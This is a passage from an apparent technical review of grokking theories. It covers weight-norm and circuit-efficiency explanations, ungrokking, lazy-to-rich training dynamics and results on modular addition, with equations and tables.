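The formula above cannot fully explain the delay in that transformer. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, unopposed decay would shrink its weights about 3,000-fold, so the loss gradient must counteract the decay for most of that time. The toy model of addition in *Omnigrok* includes such a stage, in which the network drifts slowly along the edge of the region where it still fits the data. The predicted delay is still inversely proportional to weight decay, and the transformer's delay scaled this way over roughly two orders of magnitude.

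Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, asked whether a network has to reach a particular weight norm to generalize. They trained small networks without attention on arithmetic modulo 59. The norm at the moment of grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the networks trained on 30 or 65 percent of the pairs. But when the researchers held the norm at a chosen multiple of this value, the networks still generalized, though later at larger norms. Near the usual value, each 10 percent increase in the norm roughly doubled the time. The norm thus affects how quickly a network generalizes, but the network doesn't have to reach a particular value. The effect also depends on the network's design, because LayerNorm weakens the connection between the size of the weights and the size of the outputs.

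### Two circuits with different costs

Weight norm alone doesn't explain why the solution with smaller weights should be the one that generalizes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, addressed this by comparing two families of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. Training minimizes

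$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the first term, but the weights behind them increase the second. If the generalizing circuit gives the same logits at a lower cost, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. Grokking then requires three things: a generalizing circuit has to exist, it has to be more efficient, and the network has to learn it more slowly.

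A simulation tested whether these three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. It combined two fixed lookup tables and trained the strength of each. Both tables were correct on the training data, but only one, the general table, was also correct on held-out data. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so it grew slowly if both started close to zero. The simulation grokked when the general table needed less weight norm than the other table to produce the same outputs and was slower to learn. When the general table needed more weight norm, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but not that real networks have them.

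The efficiency argument depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new training pair, so as the dataset grows, it needs a larger weight norm to produce the same logits. A generalizing circuit already handles the new pairs. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should need the same weight norm to produce the same logits.

In an invented example with logits of a given size, memorization adds 0.6 to the squared weight norm for each training pair, while the general solution adds 900 regardless of the number of pairs.

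| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of generalizing | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 900 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 2,280 | 900 | Generalizing |

The critical size here is 1,500 pairs. Doubling the weight decay would double the penalty on both circuits and leave the critical size unchanged.

Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that each kind of circuit needs to reach a given logit. They trained one-layer transformers on pairs of numbers modulo 113, with each network set up so that it should contain only one kind of circuit. For memorization, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no general rule to learn. For generalization, they used large datasets and kept networks whose logits came almost entirely from the wave-based algorithm. As predicted, memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more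 data, and generalizing networks did not. The required norm also varied widely between random seeds. The researchers suspect that some sets of key frequencies need less norm than others, which is plausible because the choice of frequencies strongly affects the margin.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If training favors the circuit that needs less weight norm, generalization should be reversible. A network that has grokked on a large dataset and then trains on one below the critical size should return to memorizing, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. They also predicted that held-out accuracy would collapse abruptly around the critical size and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

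The networks first trained on all 12,769 pairs, then on small subsets until accuracy settled. They still answered the pairs in their subset correctly. Their accuracy on the excluded pairs stayed high with larger subsets but dropped sharply to nearly zero with smaller ones, a loss of generalization called ungrokking. The accuracy curves for different weight decays almost coincided. Nine other tasks, including modular arithmetic and permutations, also showed ungrokking, and in most of them the transition did not depend on weight decay.

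The network had already trained on the pairs used to measure this collapse, so ungrokking is a kind of forgetting. Neural networks usually forget after training on new material, but here the researchers only removed training examples.

Semi-grokking is a late rise to middling accuracy. It could happen near the critical size if neither circuit dominates. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended at middling accuracy, including one at 83 percent. Others stayed there only temporarily. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent accuracy after eight million epochs, remained there for another ten million, and then rose to 100 percent as its weight norm suddenly fell.

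The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker than the evidence for ungrokking. The theory allows for semi-grokking but does not require it. In the researchers' mathematical model, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight if the outputs grow at least as fast as the square of the weights. Otherwise, the circuits share it. A transformer multiplies several layers of weights together, so a simple reading of the model suggests that one circuit should get all the weight. The researchers also suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training.

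The critical size is less definite than the theory implies. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked settled at that level with 800 to 1,000. If the outcome depended only on how much weight norm each circuit needs, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

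Even so, ungrokking is better evidence than another fit to the familiar grokking curve. Every theory of the delay is designed to produce a long flat stretch followed by a rise, and a theorist can adjust the assumptions until it does. As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported ungrokking, so they could not have adjusted their theory to match it. Their prediction that stronger weight decay would not move the transition was especially risky, because weight decay drives the whole process in their account and it would have been natural to expect the opposite.

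### What the theory takes from the reverse-engineered network

Two of the three ingredients in Varma and colleagues' account are that a generalizing circuit exists and that it develops slowly after the network has fitted the training data. They cite Nanda and colleagues as evidence for both. The idea that memorized components disappear in a cleanup phase also fits the account closely. But the efficiency argument and the theorem about how circuits share weight don't involve sines or cosines, so both would apply equally to another kind of general solution.

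To try to tell the circuits apart, the researchers project a network's logits onto all 56 patterns of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and attribute this part to the generalizing circuit. They count the rest as memorization, because nobody had worked out a memorizing algorithm to look for.

This division is imprecise, because even a purely memorized table has a part that depends only on a + b, and the projection assigns that part to the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the generalizing circuit.

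The measure, like the Fourier fraction of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, can be computed without waves. Averaging the logits at each distance of c from the correct answer around the dial, then subtracting the overall mean, gives the same result. The tests of ungrokking and semi-grokking need only accuracy.

The circuit seems to have helped Varma and colleagues develop their theory. They write that looking at these measures "was very useful to form a working theory". They also acknowledge a precursor in Nanda and colleagues' appendix and a 2023 paper by Xander Davies and colleagues with three similar ingredients. However, their theory does not depend on the Fourier algorithm as a premise.

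### Grokking while the norm rises

The main objection to weight-norm explanations is that networks can grok without weight decay, and can also grok while their weight norm increases. Gromov observed both on modular addition, and *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) later used similar runs to argue that weight norm cannot be the general cause. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it, and argues that weight-based theories ignore how a network organizes its features.

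Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent is implicitly biased toward efficient circuits, and that this bias adds to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then still be possible without weight decay, but slower.

This reply works best for cross-entropy, where larger logits always reduce the loss. A network can then become more efficient, producing larger logits relative to its norm, even as its total norm grows. The reply works less well for the experiments by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues, because both used squared loss, which sets fixed targets for the outputs. If the generalizing network has a larger norm for nearly the same training outputs, it looks less efficient. A defender could answer that the total norm includes idle weights that nothing removes without weight decay. To settle this, researchers would have to compare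 the smallest norm at which each kind of circuit can fit the data in those networks.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives weight decay a different role. After a network has fitted its data, it can keep reducing cross-entropy by scaling up its weights without changing any answers, and rounding errors can eventually stop it from learning. The paper argues that weight decay mainly prevents this scaling and the resulting errors. That could explain why some networks grok only with weight decay, but not why a grokked network should return to memorizing on a smaller dataset.

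In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used a loss designed to avoid these rounding problems. They trained a student network modulo 107 to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked modulo 113. With 20 percent of the pairs, the student generalized without weight decay while its weight norm rose. Networks without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 steps. The researchers describe this as grokking below the critical dataset size of about 25 percent, but some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized from 12 percent after millions of epochs. The student probably had enough data for the general circuit to be more efficient than memorizing, and the teacher helped it generalize sooner.

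Generalization without weight decay may also be less stable. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked while its norm kept rising, but it stopped generalizing later in the same run. With slight weight decay, the norm fell or levelled off. The collapse differs from ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues caused by removing data.

### Norm minimization after fitting

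Two papers made the informal account in *Omnigrok* mathematically precise. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak weight decay λ has two stages. The network first behaves as if there were no decay and settles on weights that minimize the training loss. At a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift through other weights that fit the training data equally well, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached a very similar result.

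A model with two weights illustrates the process. It computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly moves the weights to about (0, 2). The loss gradient is perpendicular to the line of perfect solutions, so it cannot move the weights along that line. Weight decay slowly moves them along it to (1, 1), the point on the line with the smallest norm, where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

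The model generalizes only because the smallest weights that fit its training example happen to be the right ones. If the intended rule had been "double the first number", the same example would have led to the same weights, which would give wrong answers on other inputs. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies a similar problem, where the correct solution has few nonzero entries and the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm only memorizes. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves for a regression problem that a small change in the type of norm can turn exact recovery of the correct solution into complete failure, with no training error in either case. Norm minimization therefore explains why a network's weights keep changing after it has fitted the data, but explaining why those changes improve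 its answers requires something about the task. For modular addition, circuit efficiency is one such explanation.

The proofs also do not cover the standard experiment. Musat assumes squared loss, and Boursier and colleagues exclude classification problems that a network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would then grow forever. Boursier and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, regression cannot show grokking without weight decay. This is hard to reconcile with the squared-loss runs of Gromov and of Kumar and colleagues, which showed grokking without it.

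Musat tested the theory on addition modulo 37 in a two-layer network. To simulate how the first layer changed during training, he assumed that the output layer always had the smallest weights that fitted the training data perfectly, so the training loss was zero from the start. Held-out accuracy still stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000. The embeddings formed circles of equal size in separate planes, although the equation for their motion contains no waves.

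## Delayed generalization as a late start of feature learning

In the weight-norm theories, a network generalizes late because its weights take a long time to shrink. In October 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed instead that a network first fits the training data with the internal features it started with, and generalizes only once it has changed them. Gromov had said something similar about modular addition nine months earlier. Kumar and colleagues made it a general theory, based on the mathematics of lazy training.

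### The linear approximation

Let $f(w, x)$ be a network's output for input x and weights w, and let $w_0$ be the starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to $w_0$,

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(w_0, x)$ measures how strongly each weight affects the output for x. In lazy training, the gradient's entries are the network's features. The approximation can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so training becomes linear regression on fixed features.

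The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are by comparing their slopes:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(w, x)\cdot\nabla f(w, x').$$

With squared loss, n training examples and learning rate η, gradient descent changes the output for any input x at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\left(y_\mu - f(x_\mu)\right)K(x, x_\mu).$$

An error on the training example $x_\mu$ therefore changes the output for $x$ in proportion to the kernel between $x_\mu$ and $x$. If the kernel is zero, training on $x_\mu$ does not change the output for $x$.

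This equation holds for any network. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives it in three lines and notes that it is hard to use because the kernel K is a sum over every weight, changes with the weights during training, and depends on the random starting point. In the limit of infinite width, with the usual scaling, the kernel stays fixed and these difficulties disappear, but so does feature learning. For this reason, the lectures conclude that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

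Kumar and colleagues made networks lazy by multiplying the output by a constant α. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 1, its output is $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$, and the target is 1. The slope of the output with respect to w is $2\alpha w$, so the kernel, which is the slope squared, is $4\alpha^2 w^2$. Training ends when $w^2 = 1 + 1/\alpha$, so w moves less when α is larger.

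| α | Final weight | Final kernel relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 101 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

With a large α, a tiny change in the weight is enough to reach the target, so the kernel hardly changes. The kernel contains a factor of $\alpha^2$, so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to make the output change at the same initial speed for every α.

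Larger initial weights, smaller targets and wider layers also make training lazier. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a simple linear network to trace all of these to the ratio of the initial weights' size to the target's. When this ratio is high, the output reaches the target before the weights have moved far. In the two-layer networks of Kumar and colleagues, doubling the initial weights had roughly the same effect as quadrupling α. They therefore reinterpreted the results of *Omnigrok*, arguing that large initial weights delay generalization because they make the network nearly linear in its weights.

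### A quadratic function in 100 dimensions

To study the mechanism in detail, Kumar and colleagues chose a task with no modular arithmetic in it. The input x is a list of D random numbers, each with variance 1/D, and the target is

$$y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2,$$

which depends on x along only one direction, β. The network has N neurons and fixed output weights:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i\cdot x + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\right].$$

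The parameter ε sets how strongly the neurons respond to quadratic patterns. For a wide network at the start of training, the kernel (leaving out the factor from α) is

$$K(x, x') = x\cdot x' + \varepsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2.$$

Each eigenvalue of this kernel belongs to a type of function. The larger the eigenvalue, the faster a lazy network learns functions of that type and the fewer examples it needs, roughly one divided by the eigenvalue. With D = 100 and ε = 1, the values are:

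| Type of function | Eigenvalue | Value | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1/D$ | 0.01 | about 100 |
| Quadratic | $2\varepsilon^2/D^2$ | 0.0002 | about 5,000 |

(The main text of the paper gives the second eigenvalue as $2\varepsilon/D^2$, but the derivation in its appendix leads to $\varepsilon^2$. The two agree when ε = 1.)

A lazy network needs about 5,000 examples because its initial kernel treats every direction alike, so it has to learn nearly all of the 5,050 coefficients of a general quadratic function of 100 variables. A network that can change its features only has to find β, which has 100 components. Earlier theory suggests that this takes a number of examples roughly proportional to D. So with between about 100 and 5,000 examples, a network can generalize only by learning features. If it starts lazy, it should fit the training data first and generalize later.

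Kumar and colleagues could follow this process exactly, because the network's output depends on just two averages over its neurons, the mean weight vector $\bar w$ and the matrix $M = \frac1N\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$. The test error splits into three parts:

$$\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2 - \alpha\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}M}{D}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\left\lVert\alpha\varepsilon M - \beta\beta^\top\right\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2.$$

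The first part is an error in overall scale. The second measures how poorly the neurons align with β, and the third comes from any linear function the network has learned, which is all error because the target has no linear part.

For example, let D = 100, $|\beta|^2 = 100$, α = 10 and ε = 0.1. A wide network starts with $\bar w = 0$ and M equal to the identity matrix. The first and third parts are then zero and the second is 0.495, so the network does barely better than always giving the average answer, which has an error of 0.5. With this ε, the linear eigenvalue is 5,000 times the quadratic one, so the network's fastest way to reduce its training loss is to fit a linear function. Shifting every neuron's weights by 0.5, about 5 percent of their length, in the same direction adds 0.25 to the test error. The error falls to zero only when half the neurons point along β and the other half the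 opposite way.

The measured errors followed this sequence. Test loss first rose as the linear part grew, then fell as the neurons aligned with β, starting between epochs 1,000 and 2,000. The amount of data also had the expected effect. With 50 examples the linear error never went away, with 120 it rose and then fell, and with 500 it stayed low and there was little delay.

### Lengthening and removing the delay

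On the quadratic task, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering α removed it. With a very large α, the network also ended with a high test error because it never learned good features. All of these runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

The match between the initial kernel and the task had a separate effect. A smaller ε, which makes the kernel less suited to quadratic functions, lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss. Kumar and colleagues explain that a network with poor initial features has to learn better ones, while a network with passable features can fit the data without doing so. They measure the match for any task by

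$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

where K is the initial kernel on the test inputs and y is the list of correct outputs.

This let them produce grokking on unstructured data, using random inputs with an eigenvector of the initial kernel as the labels. With the first eigenvector, which matches the kernel best, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalized. On the quadratic task, adding a small part of the final solution to the initial weights removed the early rise in test loss.

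These experiments are persuasive because the two controls are independent and both had the predicted effect. They show that a lazy start, together with unsuitable initial features and a moderate amount of data, can cause grokking.

### A network whose weights grow

Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, again with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. They trained it on 90 percent of the 529 pairs, leaving about 53 to measure generalization. The network grokked while its weight norm increased, as Gromov's network had, and varying α again changed the length of the delay. Other prime moduli between 13 and 31 gave similar curves.

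This is a clear counterexample to the idea that grokking always involves a move to smaller weights, though the grokking is mild. In one such run that the paper describes in detail, training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, and test accuracy followed between epochs 3,000 and 4,000. Power and colleagues had reported a case where test accuracy took about a thousand times as long as training accuracy.

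The quadratic task shows why the norm can rise or fall. The average squared length of a neuron's weights is D at the start and $|\beta|^2/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ in the solution, so the norm must rise if $\alpha\varepsilon$ is less than $|\beta|^2/D$ and fall if it is greater. Generalization requires the neurons to point in the right directions, and the change in their length is a by-product of how the experimenter scaled the output.

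Kumar and colleagues argue that this contradicts the central claim of Varma and colleagues, that the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one because it needs a smaller norm. They accept the rest of that theory, but describe memorization as the lazy stage of training and generalization as the rich stage. In their view, weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime because lazy training requires the weights to change in a coordinated way that preserves the kernel, and weight decay shrinks all of them regardless. They cite a proof that the kernel then changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay, which would explain why the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay.

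### Results on the transformer and on handwritten digits

To test how general the account is, Kumar and colleagues varied α in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The delay changed continuously with α and had almost vanished at α = 0.15. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 at α = 0.5 also removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. On handwritten digits, where *Omnigrok* had produced grokking with large initial weights, a very small α removed the delay without changing those weights.

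They obtained the same trend in the student–teacher task from *Omnigrok*, but they consider that task a poor example of grokking. Its outputs are continuous, so an answer counts as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the target. Accuracy seemed to show grokking at some distances and not at others, while the training and test losses fell together throughout, so they study the delay in the loss.

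Kumar and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They give no precise formula for the amount of data or training time needed to generalize, and the effects of adaptive optimizers such as AdamW "remain poorly understood". The transformer was trained with AdamW, and its loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation, long before it generalized. They attribute this early departure to weight decay and conclude in an appendix that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary.

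### A provable switch

A month later, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, gave a formula for the time, though for a different setting. They proved that networks with very large initial weights and slight weight decay stay at a kernel solution for a long time and then leave it abruptly.

The theorem covers smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by $c^L$, for some fixed L. The weights start at $s\theta_0$ with s large, and the network's initial output is zero. Training is continuous-time gradient descent with weight decay λ, which must be small when s is large. The task is either regression with squared loss or binary classification with exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the margins are large.

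During the first stage, the weights are close to $s e^{-\lambda t}\theta_0$. They shrink a great deal but hardly change direction. The usual theory of lazy training does not allow for this, because it assumes that the weights barely move. Since the output scales with the size of the weights, the factor $(s e^{-\lambda t})^L$ plays the part of α. While it is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, and the network's predictions match those of a linear model on its initial features. The factor falls to 1 at time

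$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\lambda}.$$

With s = 100 and λ = 0.001, this is about 4,605. Lyu and colleagues prove that slightly before this time, say at 90 percent of it, the network still makes the same predictions as the kernel. By 110 percent, its weights meet the first-order conditions for the smallest norm that fits the data (in regression) or the largest margin (in classification). In the example, the switch would happen between about 4,145 and 5,066. Strictly, the result holds only in the limit of very large s.

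The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*, where the delay was $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\gamma$. The new theory explains why a particular weight norm should matter, since the network can fit the data without learning features only when its norm is above that value. Boursier and colleagues also interpret their two stages this way, with the early fit as the lazy solution and the slow decrease in norm as the approach to the rich one.

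Two examples show how large the difference between the solutions can be. In the first, each input has 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, and only three of them determine the label. The solution from the first stage needs on the order of 300,000 examples to generalize, while the later one needs on the order of 100. A network trained on 256 examples grokked. In the second, the network is trained on 5 percent of the cells in an ordinary 97 × 97 multiplication table and must fill in the rest. The kernel solution puts zero in every missing cell, while the low-norm solution can use the fact that every row is a multiple of the same list. The network fitted the training cells in about ten steps and learned the others after about a million.

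The switch does not always help. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task on which the kernel solution was better. The network classified all the test examples correctly at first, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, which is chance. They call this misgrokking.

For modular addition, Lyu and colleagues offer experiments but no proof that the later solution is better. They trained a ReLU network on 40 percent of the pairs modulo 97 with plain gradient descent. It fitted the training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten times as many. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay the network still generalized, but gradually. The theorem does not strictly apply to this network, because ReLU is not smooth. The formula also gives a delay of zero for ordinary initial weights,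 where s = 1, so it can only describe how the delay grows as s increases.

Morwani and colleagues proved that waves give the largest margin, which nearly fills the gap, but their theorem uses a different norm and assumes the full table of pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues later addressed the gap more directly by proving results about how many examples lazy and rich networks need to learn modular addition.

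### Whether the derivations use the circuit

Both papers set out to explain the delay rather than the Fourier circuit, and their derivations do not assume the circuit or anything else about waves. The quadratic task has no frequencies in it, and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues applies to any task.

Kumar and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues for the algorithm and use their transformer, a standard example of grokking, to test the theory. The test compared loss curves at different values of α, which did not require knowing what algorithm the transformer had learned.

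The acknowledgements also mention discussions with Gromov, who knew about the circuit, so the circuit may have had some indirect influence. They don't include what was discussed. In any case, the theory of lazy training dates from 2018 and 2019, several years before the circuit.

Yet knowing the circuit allows a stricter test, which Kumar and colleagues did not carry out. If the transformer spent the whole delay in the lazy regime, its key frequencies should have begun to matter only shortly before the jump. But in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the excluded loss was already rising about 8,000 epochs before held-out loss fell, so feature learning was under way for most of the delay. A late start of feature learning could account for at most the first 1,400 epochs.

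### The output scale under a different optimizer

The experiments with α on the transformer are also hard to interpret. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ is right for squared loss and plain gradient descent, where the gradient is proportional to $\alpha^2$. AdamW corrects for the size of the gradients, so its steps are about the same size whatever α is. When α is small, dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ therefore makes the steps larger. It also strengthens weight decay, because standard versions of AdamW multiply the decay by the learning rate.

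If Kumar and colleagues used this rule for the transformer, as Singh and colleagues assume, the learning rate and the decay per step in the run at α = 0.15 were both 44 times their usual values. Either increase alone speeds up generalization. Raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 would have reduced both almost eightfold, which could explain why the delay came back.

When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. They suggest that α here mainly controls how sharply the network's scores translate into probabilities. They also found that the network's final activations changed continuously during training, even on the training pairs, and conclude that the transformer learns features throughout.

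This removes most of the transformer's support for the lazy-to-rich account. It does not affect the quadratic task or the addition network modulo 23, which used squared loss and plain gradient descent.

### From a switch to a difference in speed

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, accept the lazy-to-rich account and use it to cause grokking on purpose. They focus on the effective learning rate, which for optimizers like Adam is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so raises this rate, which might promote feature learning even if small weights have no advantage of their own.

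They trained a transformer on 20 percent of the pairs modulo 117 and regularly rescaled its weights to their original size. It generalized quickly and consistently when the learning rate was high enough, although its weight norm could not fall. In a version with layer normalization, they first trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed the features and made the network generalize, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. This is better evidence about causes than a sweep of α, because they intervened in the middle of training and measured the features as well as the accuracy.

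However, changing the features was not always enough for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization and kept the weights at a fixed size, the network failed to generalize at any learning rate until they also scaled down the normalized activations. They attribute the failure to attention weights that had become too concentrated to train well.

*Two Speeds of Learning* questions the idea of a switch more directly. It separates a network's last layer from the features below it and tracks the features with a measure called the critical dimension. This is the smallest number of random directions onto which the activations can be projected while a linear classifier still separates the answers at least half the time. Better features have a lower critical dimension. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, 20 to 80 percent of the total fall in critical dimension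 on training data came before generalization began, as did 5 to 50 percent of the fall on held-out data.

The paper presents this as evidence against a strict version of the account, in which features do not change at all until generalization begins. Kumar and colleagues treat laziness as a matter of degree, so slow early change is less of a problem for them than the paper implies. However, a share of 50 percent is hard to call lazy, unlike one of 5 percent.

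The same paper casts doubt on the handwritten-digit example. That network ended with a test accuracy of about 80 percent, on a task where much simpler classifiers reach nearly 98 percent. Its features got worse during the delay, as measured by fitting a new linear classifier to them. With ordinary initial weights and the full dataset, the delay disappeared. Kumar and colleagues and *Omnigrok* both used this example to argue that their theories extend beyond arithmetic, but it may show only that a badly initialized network can partly recover. Nam and colleagues similarly regard grokking in general as a special case of poor initialization.

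*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) derives the difference in speed mathematically for multilayer networks without nonlinearities, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. Once the margins are growing steadily, the time needed to reduce the loss to δ grows only as the logarithm of 1/δ. The time needed to simplify the features to a precision ε grows as a power of 1/ε. If both targets are strict, the loss therefore reaches its target long before the features do. Both results depend on assumptions about late training, and Tan and colleagues use their experiments on addition modulo 113 only as qualitative support.

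New theories often still start from the two-stage picture. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) divides its analysis of modular addition into an early stage with fixed features and a later one with learned features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) distinguishes leaving the lazy regime from learning something relevant to the task, since a kernel can change without improving. Telling the two apart requires knowing which features the task needs. For modular arithmetic, researchers can look for Fourier features, and the paper cites work by Lin (2025) in which the kernel's leading directions came to match these features as networks grokked.

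## The lazy-to-rich account applied to modular addition

Lyu and colleagues had not explained why the later, small-weight solution should be better on modular addition. In July 2024, Mohamadi and colleagues largely explained this for Gromov's two-layer network. They asked why so many different networks fail to generalize while training is lazy, and why a slight preference for small weights should later lead a network to the right answers.

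### Relabelling the numbers

Mohamadi and colleagues traced the early failure to permutation equivariance, which means that relabelling the numbers in the training data only relabels the learner's predictions. Suppose two networks learn addition modulo 7 from the same data, except that 2 and 5 are swapped as first inputs in the second network's data. Averaged over random starting weights, the second network's predictions for 5 + 4 will match the first network's predictions for 2 + 4. One-hot vectors contain no information about the order of the numbers, and the starting weights for every number come from the same distribution, so training treats all the numbers alike. They proved this equivariance for gradient descent and sketched an extension to Adam.

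A learner of this kind that does well on the addition table must do equally well, on average, on every shuffled version of it. A network that changes its features can do this because it can learn from the answers how to arrange the numbers, whereas a kernel method fixes its measure of similarity before it is given any data. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated such a kernel for a very wide network of Gromov's type. In their formula, the similarity of two pairs is proportional to 12 if the pairs are identical, 6 if they share one number in the same position and 4 if they share none. The pair (5, 4) is therefore no more similar to (6, 3), which has the same sum, than to (0, 0).

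The training pairs limit which tables a kernel method can produce. If it trains on 30 percent of the pairs, its possible predictions fill at most 30 percent of the dimensions in the space of all tables. The shuffled addition tables point almost equally in every direction, so on average the method can capture only about 30 percent of each. For n training pairs, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that

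$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{\text{error of scoring every answer zero}} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac1p - \frac{n}{p^2}\,e^{2/(p-1)}.$$

With 30 percent of the pairs modulo 113, the right-hand side is 0.69, which is an average over the whole table, including the training pairs. If the method fits the training pairs exactly, its error on the held-out pairs is at least 98 percent of the error from scoring every answer zero. A larger modulus doesn't help, because the method always needs a constant fraction of the table.

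Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a moderately wide network can fit its training data while staying in the kernel regime. Together, the two results describe the first stage of grokking, and neither proof uses waves.

The lower bound concerns squared error, while grokking curves usually show accuracy. A learner that gave each correct answer a score of 0.01 and every other answer zero would also have 98 percent of the trivial error, yet it would classify every pair correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy but leave the proof to future work.

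### Why small weights are enough

For the later stage, they measured a network's size by its largest weight, because Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li (also an author of the paper) had shown that AdamW in effect limits this quantity. They studied the task both as regression, where the network scores triples (a, b, c), and as classification, where it predicts an answer for each pair (a, b).

| | Regression | Classification |
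|---|---|---|
| Possible examples | $p^3$ triples | $p^2$ pairs |
| Needed by a kernel method (squared error) | A constant fraction | A constant fraction |
| Enough for a network with small weights | About $p^2$, or 1/p of the total | About $p^{5/3}$, or $1/p^{1/3}$ of the total |
| The same for p = 113 | About 12,800 of 1,442,897 | About 2,600 of 12,769 |

The last row ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows how the required dataset size scales but does not predict the smallest workable dataset. It is also only an upper bound on the required size. Tian later found that single-frequency neurons remain optimal with only about p log p pairs, though under squared loss and by a different argument.

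The regression proof begins with the fact that networks with small weights cannot fit arbitrary answers. If such a network does fit its training triples, it is therefore likely to be right about the others. For a network with h neurons and no weight larger than R, the test error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R^6h^2p}{n},$$

again ignoring logarithms. This would be useless if every network that could add needed large weights, so Mohamadi and colleagues also had to show that a solution with small weights exists.

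They built one from sines and cosines, with eight neurons per frequency. With $A = wa$ and $B = wb$, four of these neurons compute the squares in

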